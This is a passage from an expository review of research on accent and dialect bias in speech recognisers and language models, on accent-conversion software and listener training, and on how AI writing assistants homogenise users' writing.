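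*Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) paired the same audio with different faces, and the transcripts changed with the face. This is a machine version of the problem Flores and Rosa described when they argued that many listeners hear certain groups as deficient whatever they say.

### Word error rate

Audits of speech recognition usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. For example, the Stella paragraph includes the 11-word sentence "Ask her to bring these things with her from the store". If a recogniser returns "And ask her to bring these sings with her from store", it has added *and*, replaced *things* with *sings*, and dropped *the*. These three errors give a word error rate of about 27 per cent.

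The rate can exceed 100 per cent, because software can add more words than the speaker said. Every error also counts equally. A transcript that turns "I can't take aspirin" into "I can take aspirin" has one wrong word in four, an error rate of 25 per cent, which is slightly lower than the rate for the garbled shopping list.

The error rate also depends on what the auditor counts as correct. A speaker of African American English may say "she happy" where standard English has "she is happy". If the speaker's exact words are the standard, a recogniser that writes "she is happy" has added one word to a two-word sentence, an error rate of 50 per cent. The software has changed the speaker's grammar to standard English without being asked to, which could matter in a court record, although many readers would see nothing wrong with the transcript.

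### The recognition gap

In the best-known audit of this kind, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on recordings of Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Mojarad and Tang (2026) recount in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so Koenecke's team attributed it mainly to the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that interprets sounds, rather than to unfamiliar words or grammar.

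OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of labelled speech. Metzger and colleagues tested whether bigger systems had closed the gap between accents. They ran 16 recognisers, released between 2021 and 2025 by companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, on eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used for testing. In each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

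The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese-accented English was still 10 points worse on it than on American English. In the other, a set of speakers from the British Isles, the gap shrank but then widened again over the last few releases. The newest system, Meta's Omnilingual from November 2025, had a gap of 9.2 points, no better than the average for the whole period.

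These are worst cases by design. The accent with the highest error rate out of as many as 22 will always show a bigger gap than a typical accent, and some of that gap will be due to chance. The 16 systems also had different purposes. Meta's MMS was meant to cover as many languages as possible, and its developers acknowledged that Whisper beat it on some standard tests. The results are therefore compatible with progress at a particular company. But a bank that replaces its speech recogniser with a newer one can't assume the new one will transcribe all its callers as accurately as the old one did.

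A later recogniser sometimes does far worse than the one before it. On one list of short sentences, the error rate for people with an accent from the Ugandan language Nkore was 65 points higher with MMS than with the version of Whisper that came just before it. Metzger and colleagues took every pair of recognisers in which the later one did worse and averaged the increase in error rate. The table gives five of their eight sets.

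| Recordings | Standard accent | Average increase | Minority accent | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from a hearing test, second list | American | 2.7 points | Nkore | 14.1 points |
| Sentences in the L2-Arctic collection | American | 3.9 points | Vietnamese | 11.4 points |
| Declaration of Human Rights | American | 1.2 points | Cantonese | 3.8 points |
| Speakers from the British Isles | Southern British | 8.4 points | Irish | 16.5 points |
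| The Stella paragraph | American | 11.6 points | Korean | 11.7 points |

The differences for Irish and Korean speakers were not statistically significant. Different starting error rates may also explain part of the pattern, since a rate that doubles from 20 per cent rises by more percentage points than one that doubles from 3 per cent.

Metzger and colleagues attribute the setbacks to how developers test their systems. Of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports, only 12 considered accent diversity, while all included mainstream American English. Developers will therefore notice before release if an update worsens recognition of American English, but a caller in Uganda may be the first to notice if it worsens recognition of Nkore-accented English. Mazodze (2026) reports in *Lost in translation* that South African researchers and software vendors have made a similar complaint about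 imported voice agents.

An average can also hide which features of speech cause errors. Mojarad and Tang ran five freely available speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. They looked at the missing *is* or *are* in sentences like "she happy" and the shortening of final consonants, as in *tes'* for *test*, which also occurs in many other dialects.

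Sentences with a missing verb had error rates 10 to 14 points higher than sentences with the verb in place. The recognisers were more likely to get a word wrong when its consonants were shortened, but this raised the error rate for the whole utterance by at most about 3 points. When a sentence had both features, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the two.

Every speaker was African American, so the result can't come from recording Black and white speakers in different places with different microphones. But the sentences were not identical, which weakens the comparison. Some of the 10 to 14 points may also come from recognisers writing "she is happy" for "she happy", which is more normalisation than mishearing. The best of the five recognisers, the smallest English version of Whisper, still had an error rate of 28.5 per cent on these recordings. The study is better evidence of what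 makes African American English hard for software than of how well the best current products handle it.

### Models that answer speech directly

Many newer models reply to speech, so an accent could change the answer as well as the transcript. The evidence of harm is weaker for answers than for transcripts.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested several models on spoken multiple-choice questions, including Voxtral, from the French company Mistral. Averaged over a male and a female voice, Voxtral got 80 per cent right with American voices and 79 per cent with Indian ones. When the answer options were reversed, it got 76.75 per cent right with American voices and 77.75 per cent with Indian ones. The difference between accents is probably noise, since it changed direction when the options were reversed. Reversing the options also affected accuracy more than accent did.

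Requests for advice leave much more room for a subtly worse reply than multiple-choice questions do. *VIBE* (2026) tested speech models on open-ended tasks, using recordings of real people. Replies differed most between accents when the speaker wanted advice (8.25 on the paper's measure of difference) and least when the model was reviewing a job candidate (1.97). A higher score does not necessarily mean that some speakers got worse replies. The scores come from only 24 speakers, but the same pattern had appeared in recordings from the Speech Accent Archive, and the models with the largest differences in one collection tended to have the largest in the other.

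*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) examined the quality of replies in 2,880 exchanges between three speech models and speakers with six accents. Another AI model scored the replies. LFM2-Audio, one of the three, scored highest for helpfulness with southern British speakers and 0.59 points lower with Eastern European speakers. The replies were almost uniformly polite, and 88 per cent of the paired comparisons for respectfulness were ties, so rudeness would not have alerted Eastern European users to poorer advice.

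However, when the scoring model picked the best and worst replies from a group, no accent did significantly better or worse than mainstream American English. An effect that appears under one scoring method but not another is probably small, at least for these models.

A model that handles an accent well may still handle a dialect poorly. When a speaker with an Indian accent reads out a standard exam question, the grammar is still standard, so a model that answers correctly might do worse if the speaker phrased the question in their own words.

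### Dialect prejudice in text

Researchers can test how AI systems treat dialect using text alone. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked them to judge the speaker, without stating the speaker's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) cites this work among evidence that language models give these speakers lower employability scores.

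Abdullah and his supervisor, Rita Orji, have since run a larger test at Dalhousie University in Canada, using ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) traces their approach to a technique from the 1960s in which people rated recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents. Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing one meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had the models assess the writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate to see whether bias grew as the relationship became closer.

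The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable", which produced more than half a million scores. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

The Nigerian varieties are included to help show whether a model marks down African American English because of race or because of the dialect's low prestige, which a comparison with standard American English can't do. Nigerian Standard English is spoken by Black people and has high prestige in Nigeria, where the government and the national news media use it. Prestige is unlikely to be the reason if a model marks down Nigerian Standard English as heavily as Pidgin, but it becomes the better explanation if the model marks down only Pidgin and African American English.

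Smith quotes Abdullah as saying that ordinary tests of a model's output will not catch this kind of bias, which is why Abdullah looks at probabilities. A model might give "reliable" a probability of 30 per cent for one dialect and 20 per cent for another, yet write the same courteous sentence about both speakers. That also limits what testing probabilities can prove, because a bias that never reaches the output may never harm a tenant. But it would do harm if a letting agency's software used the probabilities to rank applicants.

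Orji argues that because the four versions mean the same thing, only the dialect can explain a difference in the scores. That is nearly right, but dialect reflects the situation as well as the person. Many Nigerians use Pidgin with friends and Standard English with officials, so a model might rate a Pidgin message to a landlord as too casual. A human landlord might do the same, and it would still be unfair to someone who writes only Pidgin. But the remedy might differ, since misjudging formality is a different mistake from reproducing contempt for a group.

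The same model can both penalise a variety of English and edit it out. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba gave OpenAI's GPT-4 four news texts, each in a Standard English and a Nigerian English version. When GPT-4 rewrote the Nigerian versions, it replaced Nigerian features with foreign ones. When it rated them for professionalism, it gave them lower scores and described local usage as informal or mistaken. The sample is very small, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Still, if an employer screened letters with a model like this, the developer would be supplying both the cause of the lower scores and a way to avoid them, since applicants would have a reason to have the same model edit their letters first.

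*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) tested whether a speaker's apparent identity changed how language models classified hate speech. Traces of dialect in the text changed the classification more often than an explicit statement of the speaker's identity did. Training may have made the models more cautious when a text mentions ethnicity, but not when its grammar reflects a dialect. Larger models changed their classifications less often, so they may treat speakers more consistently.

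### Training systems on more varied speech

If recognisers fail on speech that was rare in their training data, the obvious remedy is to train them on more of it. In *AfriVox*, Awobade, Sanni and colleagues did this for three Nigerian languages and cut a speech model's word error rate by up to 54 per cent in relative terms, for example from 50 per cent to 23. The gain might be smaller for Nigerian-accented English, because a model that can already recognise English would have less to learn.

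More speech of every kind also helps, but not necessarily evenly. Among the recognisers Mojarad and Tang tested were two sizes of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns mostly from untranscribed recordings. Everyone gained from the larger one, which had an overall error rate 5.8 points lower. But a missing *is* or *are*, a feature of the dialect, raised the error rate by similar amounts in both, 13 points in the larger model and 11 in the smaller.

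Training a speech recogniser on equal amounts of each dialect does not guarantee equal results. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2023 study of Irish in which a recogniser trained this way still handled some dialects better than others. They suggest choosing training recordings for the particular features that cause errors, whereas most earlier attempts have worked with whole accent groups. For African American English, that would mean including plenty of sentences like "she happy", and fewer chosen only because the speaker is Black.

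Such recordings and texts are scarce. African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in the open text collections that developers use to train language models, and some speech recognisers use language models to guess the next word. Common quality filters also discard African American English as bad writing more often than mainstream American English, which shifts the training data towards mainstream English before training begins.

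Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, worked with Google to record about 600 hours of African American English for this purpose. That is less than a thousandth of the amount of speech used to train Whisper. But adapting an existing recogniser takes much less data than training one from scratch, so 600 hours could be useful, especially if the recordings contain many examples of the features that cause errors.

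Testing is cheaper than collecting hundreds of hours of speech, because a few dozen speakers of each accent are enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy. Orji recommends that any organisation test a language model on its users' dialects before releasing it to the public. A company that finds a problem could retrain the system, choose another supplier, or convert callers' accents before their speech reaches the recogniser, though this last option would again be normalisation.

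### How people respond to errors

In an audit, a volunteer reads a paragraph once and the researcher counts the errors. But when a bank's phone system gets an account number wrong, the caller may repeat it more slowly, try a different accent, ask for a human or hang up. Mojarad and Tang cite research by Mengesha and colleagues (2021) in which African Americans described changing their speech so that devices would recognise it.

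A company's own records are a poor substitute for an audit. If callers from Glasgow learn to sound less Glaswegian on the phone, the recogniser's error rate for Glasgow will fall even though the software hasn't improved. The figures will also look better if callers give up altogether, because they will drop out of the records. An audit avoids both problems by using speech that people produced for some other purpose. But it can't measure the effort callers put into being understood, and sparing them that effort is part of the purpose of adapting systems to people.

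Transcription errors also affect how other people judge a speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) took four TED talks about starting businesses, all by men of South Asian appearance, and used AI to produce each talk in two accents. Subtitle errors made by the software lowered viewers' ratings of the speaker and of what he said. A word error rate counts the wrong words but does not measure this effect.

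Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes companies that transcribe and score job interviews, schools that use speech recognition in reading tests, and software that listens during doctors' appointments. Speakers can correct subtitles they can see, but in these cases they may never see the transcript. An applicant whose answers the transcript garbled would know only that someone else got the job, and would have no reason to complain or to speak differently next time.

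## Laboratory tests of accent conversion and of listeners' ability to adapt

Human listeners have trouble with unfamiliar accents too. In *Perceptual Adaptation to Foreign-Accented English*, Bradlow, Bent and colleagues (2009) named three ways to help: training the speakers, altering their speech by computer, or training the listeners. Engineers have since worked on altering speech and speech scientists on training listeners, mostly in separate experiments.

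### How a converter changes an accent

An accent converter has to separate what someone says, whose voice it is, and how they pronounce the words. *TokAN* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in three stages.

In the first stage, the software cuts the speech into slices a fiftieth of a second long and replaces each slice with the closest of 1,024 codes, each standing for a kind of speech sound. The codes preserve most of the difference between an *s* and a *th*, but little of what makes a voice recognisable. The software also merges repeated codes, so a long *s* and a short one come out the same.

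The second stage resembles machine translation. A model turns the speaker's sequence of codes into the sequence a native speaker would probably have produced. For example, Mandarin has no *th*, so a Chinese speaker of English may say "sink" for "think", and the model restores the *th*. It has to use the rest of the sentence to tell which word the speaker meant.

The third stage turns the new codes back into sound. It uses a speaker embedding, a numerical summary of the original voice, so the result should still sound like the same person.

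To learn the second stage, a model needs pairs of recordings that differ only in accent. Ideally the same person would say each sentence in both accents, but Quamer, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PHONOS* that people who speak English as a second language generally can't produce a native-sounding version, so engineers have to create one. Quamer and colleagues had a text-to-speech program read each Indian speaker's sentence in an American accent, fitted the result to the speaker's timing and pauses, and re-created it in the speaker's voice. Bai and colleagues also worked in the other direction, pairing real native recordings with artificial accented versions. Either way, one recording in each pair is synthetic, and the converter may learn its flaws.

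Bai and colleagues then improved their model by trial and error. The model produced 12 versions of each sentence, and other software scored each one on whether the words were still recognisable and whether the accent sounded American or English.

### Why live calls are harder

A converter that works on a recording can use the whole sentence to identify each word. Suppose a speaker who often pronounces a final *d* as *t* says something that sounds like "seat". If the next words are "of doubt", the speaker meant "seed". A live converter has to produce the word before the speaker says "of doubt".

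Waiting longer would help, but people notice delays in conversation. *DarkStream* (2025), which describes software for disguising voices in real time, puts the limit at about 320 milliseconds. With 140 milliseconds of look-ahead, its total delay was 203 milliseconds. Doubling the look-ahead pushed the delay past the limit. The computation took very little time, so a faster chip would not solve the problem.

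One of the first live accent converters, described in *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement* (2025), had a delay of 800 milliseconds. PHONOS, which changes Indian accents to American ones, cut this to 241 milliseconds on a graphics card and 370 on an ordinary processor. But it uses only 120 milliseconds of upcoming speech, less than a typical syllable.

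Rhythm is another difficulty. When TokAN set its own timing, the length of a sentence changed by 19 per cent on average. A live converter can't do that for long without falling behind the speaker or running out of speech to convert. When Bai and colleagues made TokAN keep the original length, its naturalness score fell from 71 out of 100 to 63, probably because it drew out some syllables to match the speaker's slower pace. PHONOS leaves rhythm and pauses unchanged, so some of the accent remains.

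### What the tests measure

Researchers usually judge a converter on how intelligible the words are, how strong the accent still is, whether the voice still resembles the speaker's, and whether the speech sounds natural. People normally rate the last three, but most of these papers estimate intelligibility from the word error rate of a speech recogniser, often one trained only on native speech.

Bai and colleagues compared TokAN with several other systems, including the general voice-imitation model VEVO and *CosyAccent* (2026), which some of the same researchers had developed. The test sentences came from American speakers and from speakers with Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese accents. Twenty-five people rated a sample of the results. The last column of the table shows a software measure of how closely the output matches the original voice, with higher numbers meaning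 a closer match.

| Version | Naturalness (out of 100) | Accent strength (out of 100) | Word error rate | Rated native by software | Match to original voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 60 | 47 | 15.8% | 74% | – |
| TokAN with the accent stage left out | 61 | 43 | 14.0% | 79% | 0.59 |
| VEVO | 62 | 41 | 28.9% | 96% | 0.58 |
| CosyAccent | 65 | 27 | 12.4% | 90% | 0.35 |
| TokAN | 71 | 22 | 9.2% | 99% | 0.37 |

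TokAN reduced errors for all six foreign accents. The error rate fell from 31 per cent to 18 for Vietnamese speakers, and from 12 per cent to 6 for Hindi speakers. For American speakers, the error rate was already low and rose slightly, from 2.5 per cent to 2.8.

VEVO's results show why one measure is not enough. The accent-detecting software rated its output as almost certainly native, but the recogniser got nearly twice as many words wrong as it did with the original recordings, and human raters still heard a fairly strong accent. Bai and colleagues explain that the software checks only whether the sounds resemble native ones, not whether they are the right sounds for the sentence. TokAN's developers used the same accent detector to train it, so the human ratings are better evidence that it works than its 99 per cent score.

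Removing the accent also made the voice less recognisable. The match to the original voice was 0.59 without the accent stage and 0.37 with full conversion. A person's accent is apparently part of what makes them sound like themselves, so a converter can't remove it completely without losing some of the likeness.

Listeners rated TokAN's artificial speech as more natural than recordings of real people. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Its listeners tended to rate the speech of Japanese speakers of English as less natural if their English was less proficient. This link was generally weakest when the instructions asked listeners to judge the recordings as non-native speech, but it never disappeared. A converter can therefore score higher for naturalness just by removing an accent, even if the result sounds no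 more human.

In a test of the live PHONOS system, 20 listeners rated the Indian speakers' accent on a nine-point scale at 5.00 before conversion and 4.14 afterwards. Genuine American recordings scored 3.90, so conversion closed most of a fairly small gap. But the word error rate rose from 11 per cent to 24 per cent.

The extra errors came from the part of the system that encodes speech, not from the change of accent. When Quamer and colleagues ran Indian speech through the same system without changing the accent, the error rate was even higher, at 35 per cent, whereas the rate for American speech rose only from 5 to 7 per cent. The encoder had learned mainly from native speakers, so it lost information from Indian voices before the accent stage could help. This is the same recognition gap that the audits found, in a tool meant to make accents matter less. Quamer and colleagues built PHONOS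 to protect speakers' privacy, not to help listeners, and commercial products may well do better.

*AccentCanvas* (2026) can add an accent as well as remove one, and in both directions it came closer to the requested accent than the systems it was compared with. However, when it added a foreign accent to native speech, the word error rate was 17.1 per cent, against 5.8 for TokAN. Some of those errors may be due to a more convincing accent, because speech recognisers make more mistakes on foreign accents even when every word is correct.

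### A strong accent can be easy to understand

In 1995 the linguists Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing published a study of Mandarin speakers' English that separated three things people often treat as one. Listeners wrote down what they heard, which measured intelligibility, then rated how easy the speech was to understand (comprehensibility) and how strong the accent was. They sometimes rated the accent as heavy in sentences they had written down perfectly.

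Accents can still cause difficulty. *Processing changes when listening to foreign-accented speech* cites several experiments, including some by Munro and Derwing, in which listeners misidentified words in accented speech. But a heavy accent is not always hard to follow, so Babel and Cardoso call it a leap in logic for Telus to answer complaints about "heavy foreign accents" by masking them. They add that if comprehension were the only aim, one might expect Telus to use the software on agents from Newfoundland or French-speaking Quebec, but nothing public suggests that it does.

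So a demonstration in which an Indian agent comes out sounding American shows only that the accent has changed. To show that conversion helps people understand, someone has to test listeners' comprehension. TokAN's lower error rate is encouraging, but it was measured with a recogniser trained on native speech, which may misrecognise pronunciations that people understand easily. The benefit is probably smaller for a manager who has worked with Indian colleagues for years than for a customer who has never spoken to anyone from India.

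In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (April 2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues took recordings of 20 people who spoke standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, and used three commercial voice-cloning products to make copies of each voice saying the same sentences. Sixty-seven native Mandarin speakers then rated, on five-point scales, how easy each recording was to understand and how much each clone sounded like the original speaker.

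Listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers. They also thought the clones of accented speakers sounded less like the real person. This was clear for two of the three products but not for ElevenLabs, whose clones got lower similarity ratings for everyone. The most likely explanation is that cloning weakened the accent, which made the speech clearer and the speaker less recognisable. Software measures of voice similarity did not detect this change once Yang and colleagues allowed for how much each person's voice naturally varied, so a company that relied on these measures could miss a change that listeners notice.

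The study is only indirect evidence about accent conversion. The cloning products worked from a written transcript, so they could not misrecognize a word, as a live converter might. The accented and standard voices also came from different collections, and differences in recording quality or speaking style may explain part of the larger gain. Yang and colleagues use "intelligibility" for what Munro and Derwing call comprehensibility, meaning how easy the speech felt to understand. They also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region, who might have found the original speech perfectly clear, so the result applies only to outsiders.

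### Training the listener

Accents follow regular patterns, so a model can learn to convert them, and people can learn the same patterns. Spanish words don't begin with *sk*, so a Spanish speaker may say "esky" for "sky". A listener who has noticed this can more easily recognize "eschool" as "school".

Listeners start adapting to foreign accents quickly. In *Processing changes when listening to foreign-accented speech*, English speakers responded slowly to Spanish-accented sentences at first, but had less difficulty after a minute. According to *From first encounters to longitudinal exposure*, as few as 18 sentences can make listeners significantly faster and more accurate with a Spanish or Mandarin accent. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, most of the improvement came within the first ten trials. But listeners improved about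 as much with a native accent at that stage, so some of the gain probably came from getting used to the task. Exposure also led listeners to judge the speaker more favourably, which matters if an accent harms people partly through what others think of them.

Learning to understand one person is useful, but a customer who phones a call centre will probably get a different agent each time. In a 2008 study, Ann Bradlow and Tessa Bent tested whether practice with some accented speakers helps listeners understand others. Groups of ten English speakers wrote down 160 recorded sentences over two days, with added noise and no feedback. Those who practised on five Mandarin-accented speakers were better at understanding a sixth than those who had heard only Americans. Practice on just one Mandarin-accented speaker did not help with another, and even practice on five did not help with a Slovak accent.

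Baese-Berk, Bradlow and Wright (2013), in *Accent-independent adaptation to foreign accented speech*, repeated the training with five speakers, whose accents were Thai, Korean, Hindi, Romanian and Mandarin. Listeners in this group did as well with a new Mandarin-accented speaker as those who had heard only Mandarin accents, and better with the Slovak speaker. They estimated that someone who would otherwise have caught 80 per cent of the words would catch about 89 per cent from the Mandarin speaker and 91 per cent from the Slovak one.

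These results could easily have depended on who happened to take part, because each group had ten people and each accent had one test speaker. Jin, Zhu and Jaeger, in *Latent speech representations learned through self-supervised learning predict listeners' generalization of adaptation*, describe a much larger replication from 2021, with 320 listeners, four test speakers and 80 practice sentences instead of 160. Contrary to the original finding, practice on one Mandarin-accented speaker could be enough to help with another. Jin and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that listeners did better on words that the practice speaker and the new speaker pronounced alike. On this view, hearing several speakers helps mainly because one of them is more likely to resemble the next person the listener meets.

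Similarity between speakers only partly explains when practice on one helps with another. In *Generalized perceptual adaptation to second-language speech*, Bradlow, Bassard and Paller (2023) trained listeners on 60 sentences and tested them about 11 hours later. The study had 195 listeners and four speakers, whose first languages were Portuguese, Farsi, Spanish and Turkish. Practice carried over between some speakers but not others. Sometimes practice on one speaker helped with a second but not the other way round, even though the two speakers are equally similar in either direction. The practice speaker's clarity also seemed to matter, so it may be best to start with someone fairly easy to follow.

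The largest of these experiments found the smallest gains. In *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, Aoki and Zellou (2025) gave most of their 815 American listeners 39 practice sentences from one Mandarin-accented speaker, then tested everyone on another. Practice helped when the new speaker talked casually. Someone who would have caught 35 per cent of the final words without practice would catch roughly 40 to 45 per cent with it. Practice made no clear difference when the new speaker talked as if to someone hard of hearing, perhaps because that speech was already easier to understand and left listeners less to learn.

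Aoki and Zellou altered the pitch and resonance of some listeners' practice recordings so that one man sounded like three different people. This produced the best results of all when both the practice and the test used casual speech, although the extra benefit was weak. Voice-altering software could therefore also help train listeners by turning a few recordings into a more varied set.

### Comparing the two remedies

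Accent conversion works from the first word of the first call, with a delay of about a quarter of a second, while practice takes at least a few minutes. But the benefit of conversion ends when someone switches it off, whereas a listener who has practised needs no software on the next call and may find other speakers easier to understand too.

Whether it is more practical to train listeners or convert accents depends on how many listeners there are. Aoki and Zellou paid participants about $9 an hour, and those who practised before the test got $1.10 more than those who didn't, which suggests that the practice took around seven minutes. A new engineer's ten colleagues would need a little over an hour in total. A bank's million customers would need about 120,000 hours, and hardly any of them would agree to do a listening exercise before getting help. Converting the accents of a thousand agents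 is much easier to organise, although the bank has to keep paying for it.

Customers might adapt to an accent without doing an exercise. Bradlow and colleagues reported in 2009 that people adapted to accented speech that played in the background while they solved a puzzle. A company could record its hold messages in its agents' accents, which would cost almost nothing. It is uncertain whether a few minutes on hold would be enough, since the main training in that research took two hours.

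The remedies also put the burden on different people. Training listeners takes up their time but doesn't change the speaker's voice. With accent conversion, the employer pays for the software, but the speaker loses some of what makes their voice recognisable and may take the blame if the software garbles a word.

Nobody seems to have tested conversion against listener training with the same speakers and listeners. Existing results can't be compared because the conversion studies mostly count a speech recogniser's errors, while the training studies count human errors in noise. A proper trial would randomly assign customers to hear the same agents unaltered, converted, or unaltered after ten minutes of listening practice, then check whether they wrote down the right reference number. It should also include a second call a week later, with a new agent and no conversion, to test whether customers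 who had heard only converted speech had missed the chance to learn to understand the accent.

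## Controlled experiments on AI writing assistance

No controlled trial has compared accent conversion with its alternatives, but many have tested AI writing assistance. Researchers usually randomly assign people to write with an AI assistant or alone, then compare the results. With enough texts in each group, they can also measure how much the assistant homogenises writing.

### Measuring how alike texts are

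The simplest measures count shared wording, such as runs of words that appear in both texts. Another method is to compress all the texts as one file, which shrinks more when phrases repeat. But these measures can miss the similarity between two essays that make the same argument in different words.

To catch that, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content and style get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

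cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the square root of *a*₁² + *a*₂² + …, and |*b*| is defined the same way. A result of 1 means the numbers in the two lists are in the same proportions, and 0 means the lists have no overlap.

A count of sentences on each topic can stand in for an embedding, which in practice has hundreds or thousands of numbers with no plain meaning. Suppose three people write essays about their favourite meal, and a chatbot adds one sentence about family, one about taste and one about cost to each essay. This example and its marks are invented.

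| Writer | Sentences on family, taste, cost | After the chatbot's additions | Mark before | Mark after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 4, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Carla | 1, 0, 4 | 2, 1, 5 | 6 | 7 |

The additions raise the similarity between any two of the essays from 4/17 (0.24) to 17/30 (0.57). The three become much more alike even though the chatbot deleted nothing and a marker who prefers broader coverage rates each one higher.

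*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) calculates the similarity of a group of texts by finding each text's average similarity to all the others and then averaging the results. It uses eleven measures, seven of them based on embeddings, because there is no agreed best measure.

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, found the same pattern in real essays. They had 247 people write two short essays each, some alone and some with advice from ChatGPT or Claude. With one assistant, the essays scored 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale, but the average similarity of their ideas rose by a small but statistically significant amount, from 0.735 to 0.748. Answers to the same question resemble one another even without AI, so a score like 0.748 means little without a comparison group.

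### Writers from different cultures

An assistant with one default style will change some people's writing more than others'. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each wrote at least 50 words in English on their favourite food, public figure and festival, plus an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half got autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

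The suggestions appeared at the slightest pause in typing, sometimes before the writer had named a food. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the favourite festival. In a preliminary check, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian, so the first few words probably mattered most.

Indian participants relied on the suggestions more than Americans did, with the AI supplying about 53 per cent of the characters in their final texts, against 42 per cent for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues report that the suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, in both style and choice of subject. Some described their own food and festivals as an outsider would.

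The paper also concludes that Americans gained more efficiency from the AI, but this is true only of writing speed per accepted suggestion, which matters little to someone who just wants to finish the email. Average time per task fell by 35 per cent for Indians, from 278 seconds to 180, and by 30 per cent for Americans, from 232 to 161. The two reductions were not significantly different.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, found that AI can move Americans away from their usual style too, which suggests that the model's American origins may not fully explain the effect. Their 86 Japanese and 89 American participants, all in full-time jobs, wrote three emails to a boss in their own language. One asked for a favour, one disagreed with a decision and one refused a task. Everyone wrote the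 first email without AI. For the other two, they could call up an AI draft, which was direct for one email and full of apologies and softened requests for the other.

The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. In the first email, which they wrote alone, Japanese participants used more of these markers than Americans did. The table shows how the count changed from that email.

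| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Participants' writing changed most when the draft differed from their own habits. This is partly because they kept about nine-tenths of whatever draft they received, so a draft that already resembled their own writing couldn't change it much.

Individual differences also shrank. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra marker per 100 words in a person's unaided email was associated with a 0.93 lower change from that email to the AI-assisted one, so a gap of ten markers between two writers would shrink to about 0.7. Some of this shrinkage would happen without AI, because a single email is a noisy sample of how someone writes. The experiment also gave everyone with the same task and style an identical draft, which real assistants would not do.

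Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that differed most in style, so everyday effects are probably smaller. Japanese prompts produced more indirect drafts than English ones, with 10.5 markers of indirectness per 100 words against 7.8. The main results also leave out participants who did not ask for both drafts, who were 3 per cent of the Japanese and 36 per cent of the Americans. Some of those who used neither draft said that writing the email themselves felt more genuine.

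### Edits that change the meaning

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI preserves a writer's meaning, as people expect when they ask it to polish their style. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in any way they liked. About half of the 55 used it heavily, and their essays were 68.9 per cent more likely to be neutral than essays by people without AI. The increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 unaided essays took no side, about 51 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would do the same.

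But the participants chose how heavily to use the AI. Those with no firm opinion about money may have been the most willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. The 68.9 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the AI's effect on people's arguments.

A second test avoids that problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with an expert's comments and each student's revision. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the results with the students' revisions. The students' changes were small and moved the essays' embeddings in many directions. The three models made larger changes and moved the embeddings in much the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31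 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent.

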